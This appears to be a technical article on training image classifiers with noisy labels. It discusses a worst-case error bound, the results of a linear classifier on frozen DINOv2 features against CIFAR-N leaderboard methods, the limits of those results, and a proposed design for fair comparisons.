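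The signal connects errors on noisy labels with errors on clean ones. For a threshold κ, ε is the share of images whose signal is κ or less.

1. On images with a signal above κ, each point of unnecessary error on the noisy labels costs at most 1/κ points of accuracy on the clean ones.
2. On the remaining images, a classifier may get everything wrong, which costs at most ε.
3. The classifier's error therefore exceeds the lowest possible clean error by at most ε + (1/κ) × its excess error on the noisy labels.

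Suppose 96% of images have a signal above 0.25, and a classifier's noisy error is one point above the minimum. Its clean error is then at most 4 + 4 = 8 points above the minimum.

The second part of the excess shrinks with more data. For a classifier that minimises the number of disagreements with n noisy labels, it falls in proportion to (1/κ)√(V/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. This assumes the family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels.

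The first part remains as n grows, and no method can avoid it in general. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is some problem with the same ε and κ on which its expected excess error is at least (1 − 1/K)ε, plus a term that shrinks with n. With ten classes, the part that does not shrink is at least 0.9ε in the worst case for any method, and at most ε for a method that ignores the noise. Im and Grigas's earlier bounds for two classes differed by a factor of 48.

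A weak signal is a smaller problem than a missing one because, when M(x) is positive, the correct class is still the most likely noisy class and enough data will reveal it. Under a further condition on how many images have weak signals, the permanent loss falls to the share of images on which the most likely noisy class differs from the most likely clean one.

If every image has one definite class, that share is zero exactly when the correct label is the most common one for each image. The chance and direction of errors can otherwise depend on the image in any way. If images can be truly ambiguous, only uniform flipping is always harmless, though its rate may vary from image to image.

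### A linear classifier on pretrained features

The theory describes classifiers that do not memorise label errors, but large networks trained from random weights do memorise them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues therefore split training into two steps. First, a network that has already learned from unlabelled images converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. They then train a linear classifier on these features and the noisy labels with the ordinary loss. This classifier has little capacity to memorise individual errors because it has so few adjustable weights.

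The main features come from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. The classifier is standard logistic regression without augmentation, and cross-validation on the noisy labels sets its regularisation strength and number of iterations. With 50% uniform flipping on CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 99.11% accuracy, compared with 99.25% with clean labels.

The table compares this approach on human labels with four methods from the CIFAR-N leaderboard. ProMix and PLS select examples, and ILL treats noisy labels as imprecise information about the true ones.

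| Method | Aggregate | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65 | 97.39 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| PLS | 96.09 | 95.86 | 93.78 | 73.25 |
| ILL | 96.40 | 96.06 | 93.55 | 68.07 |
| DivideMix | 95.01 | 95.16 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.69 | 98.80 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| Linear, features from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.78 | 91.66 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| Linear, features from ImageNet | 89.18 | 88.63 | 85.32 | 62.89 |

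The linear classifier with DINOv2 features beat every leaderboard method on five of the six label sets, which include Random 2 and Random 3. It led by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N and lost only on Worst, where ProMix beat it by 0.6 points.

The result on Worst also shows how much human errors harm a classifier that hardly memorises. Its accuracy was 99.10% with 40% uniform flipping and 95.71% on Worst, where 40.2% of labels are wrong, so it made nearly five times as many mistakes on Worst. The two datasets match only in their noise rate, so confusions between classes may account for part of the difference.

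In April 2026, ProMix, a 2022 method, still ranked first on Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10N-Worst* leaderboard with 96.16%, followed by PSSCL with 95.12%, PGDF with 93.65% and ILL with 93.58%. The linear classifier would rank second but is not listed. Other recent results may also be missing, because the site draws on an archive of an older leaderboard.

### What the linear result leaves open

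The linear classifier's high scores come mostly from the DINOv2 features. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of other images, an advantage that the leaderboard methods did not have. With features that a ResNet-50 learned from unlabelled CIFAR images alone, the linear classifier fell 3.2 points below DivideMix on Aggregate and 13 points below on CIFAR-100N.

A fairer test gives every method the same features. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2 features with the ordinary loss, two robust losses, ELR, and a method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. On Worst, the noisiest CIFAR-10N set, the five results lay between 95.47% and 96.66%. The best, a robust loss based on the sigmoid function, was a percentage point above the ordinary loss and slightly ahead of ProMix. On CIFAR-100N the ordinary loss was best. Strong features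 therefore shrink the differences between these methods without removing them.

Under heavy human label noise, freezing pretrained features can give much higher accuracy than fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning all the weights of a smaller DINOv2 network after training a linear classifier on it raised accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 labels from 96.09% to 98.23%, but lowered accuracy with the noisy human labels in Worst from 91.14% to 67.42%. Jiang and colleagues recommended fine-tuning as a defence against label noise after comparing it with training from random weights.

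"Nearly optimal" refers to the worst case, so another method may still do much better on a particular dataset. With random-projection noise, the linear classifier reached 98.20% at a nominal 30%, 93.35% at 40% and 74.67% at 50%. Garg and colleagues reported 93.04% for DivideMix at 50%, though the two papers may use different versions of the noise generator. The linear classifier's drop at 50% is expected in theory, because the signal is then close to zero for nearly every image. DivideMix can still succeed by exploiting regularities that the worst-case bound does not assume.

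Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues compared these results with Xia and colleagues' published results for their part-dependent method. That method used neither augmentation nor pretraining, so the gap reflects the strength of DINOv2 more than the merit of ignoring the noise.

They also estimate that images without any signal make up at most 4% of CIFAR-10N under the Worst labels. They get this estimate by comparing two linear classifiers, one trained on clean labels and the other on noisy ones. The classifiers' accuracies differ by 3.5 points, so they must disagree on at least 3.5% of the test images. The 4% figure therefore nearly restates the accuracy loss and is not independent evidence for the theory.

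The paper reports zero spread for the linear classifier because logistic regression gives the same result each time it is fitted to the same labels. Its accuracies on the three single-worker sets range from 98.65% to 98.80%, which suggests that changing the annotators matters little there. But in a simulation with 400 points in two classes and 45% uniform flipping, accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 92.6% between draws of the noise. Two of the five simulated trials have identical figures at every noise rate, probably because of a copying error, so there may be only four distinct trials.

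Images unlike DINOv2's training data could be another weak point. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs more extensive experiments. Gu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the damage from rater noise on tissue scans.

### A design for a fair comparison

A comparison of six training methods on CIFAR-10 could avoid most of these problems by using nine noisy training sets. Three would come directly from the sources of error the experimenter wants to study, and the other six would be controls, two for each of the three.

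1. Use one set of human labels, because generated labels may favour methods that people's errors would defeat. Random 1 from CIFAR-10N is a better choice than Worst, which exaggerates the errors on hard images.
2. Add noise from two generators of different kinds, such as simulated raters and degraded images. At about 50% noise, Co-teaching was far ahead of plain training with the medical generator and far behind it with degraded images, so a single generator can support either conclusion. Neither should come from the same paper as a method under test.
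3. Count the wrong labels in each of these three sets and build a uniformly flipped control with the same rate. Nominal rates can be wrong, and the control shows how much the old benchmark would have misled.
4. Build a second control for each set with the same average transition matrix. The change from the first control to the second measures the effect of which classes the annotators confuse. The change from the second control to the original set measures the effect of which images they mislabel. On CIFAR-10N, a control of this kind reversed the order of plain training and two noisy-label methods.
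5. Give every method, including plain training, the same network, augmentation and number of trial settings, for example 30. Select the settings and the epoch on noisy validation labels, because clean ones are a resource that most users lack. Methods that need the noise rate should estimate it within the same budget. Report last-epoch accuracy beside the selected one to reveal methods that depend on stopping at the right time.
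6. Include a linear classifier on strong frozen features with the ordinary loss, and run the noisy-label methods on the same features where possible. A method that beats only a network trained from random weights may be solving a problem that pretraining already removes.
7. Repeat the final comparison at least five times with new draws of the synthetic noise, and train all methods on the same draw each time. The differences between methods within a draw then exclude the luck of the draw itself. For human labels, Random 2 and Random 3 can serve as further draws.

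With 30 trial settings and five final runs, the design requires 9 × 6 × 35 = 1,890 training runs. On frozen features, most of these runs only fit a linear classifier, which takes little computing time. Researchers who train full networks could save the most computing time by tuning each method once per source of error instead of once per control, though the chosen settings may then suit the original noise better than its controls.
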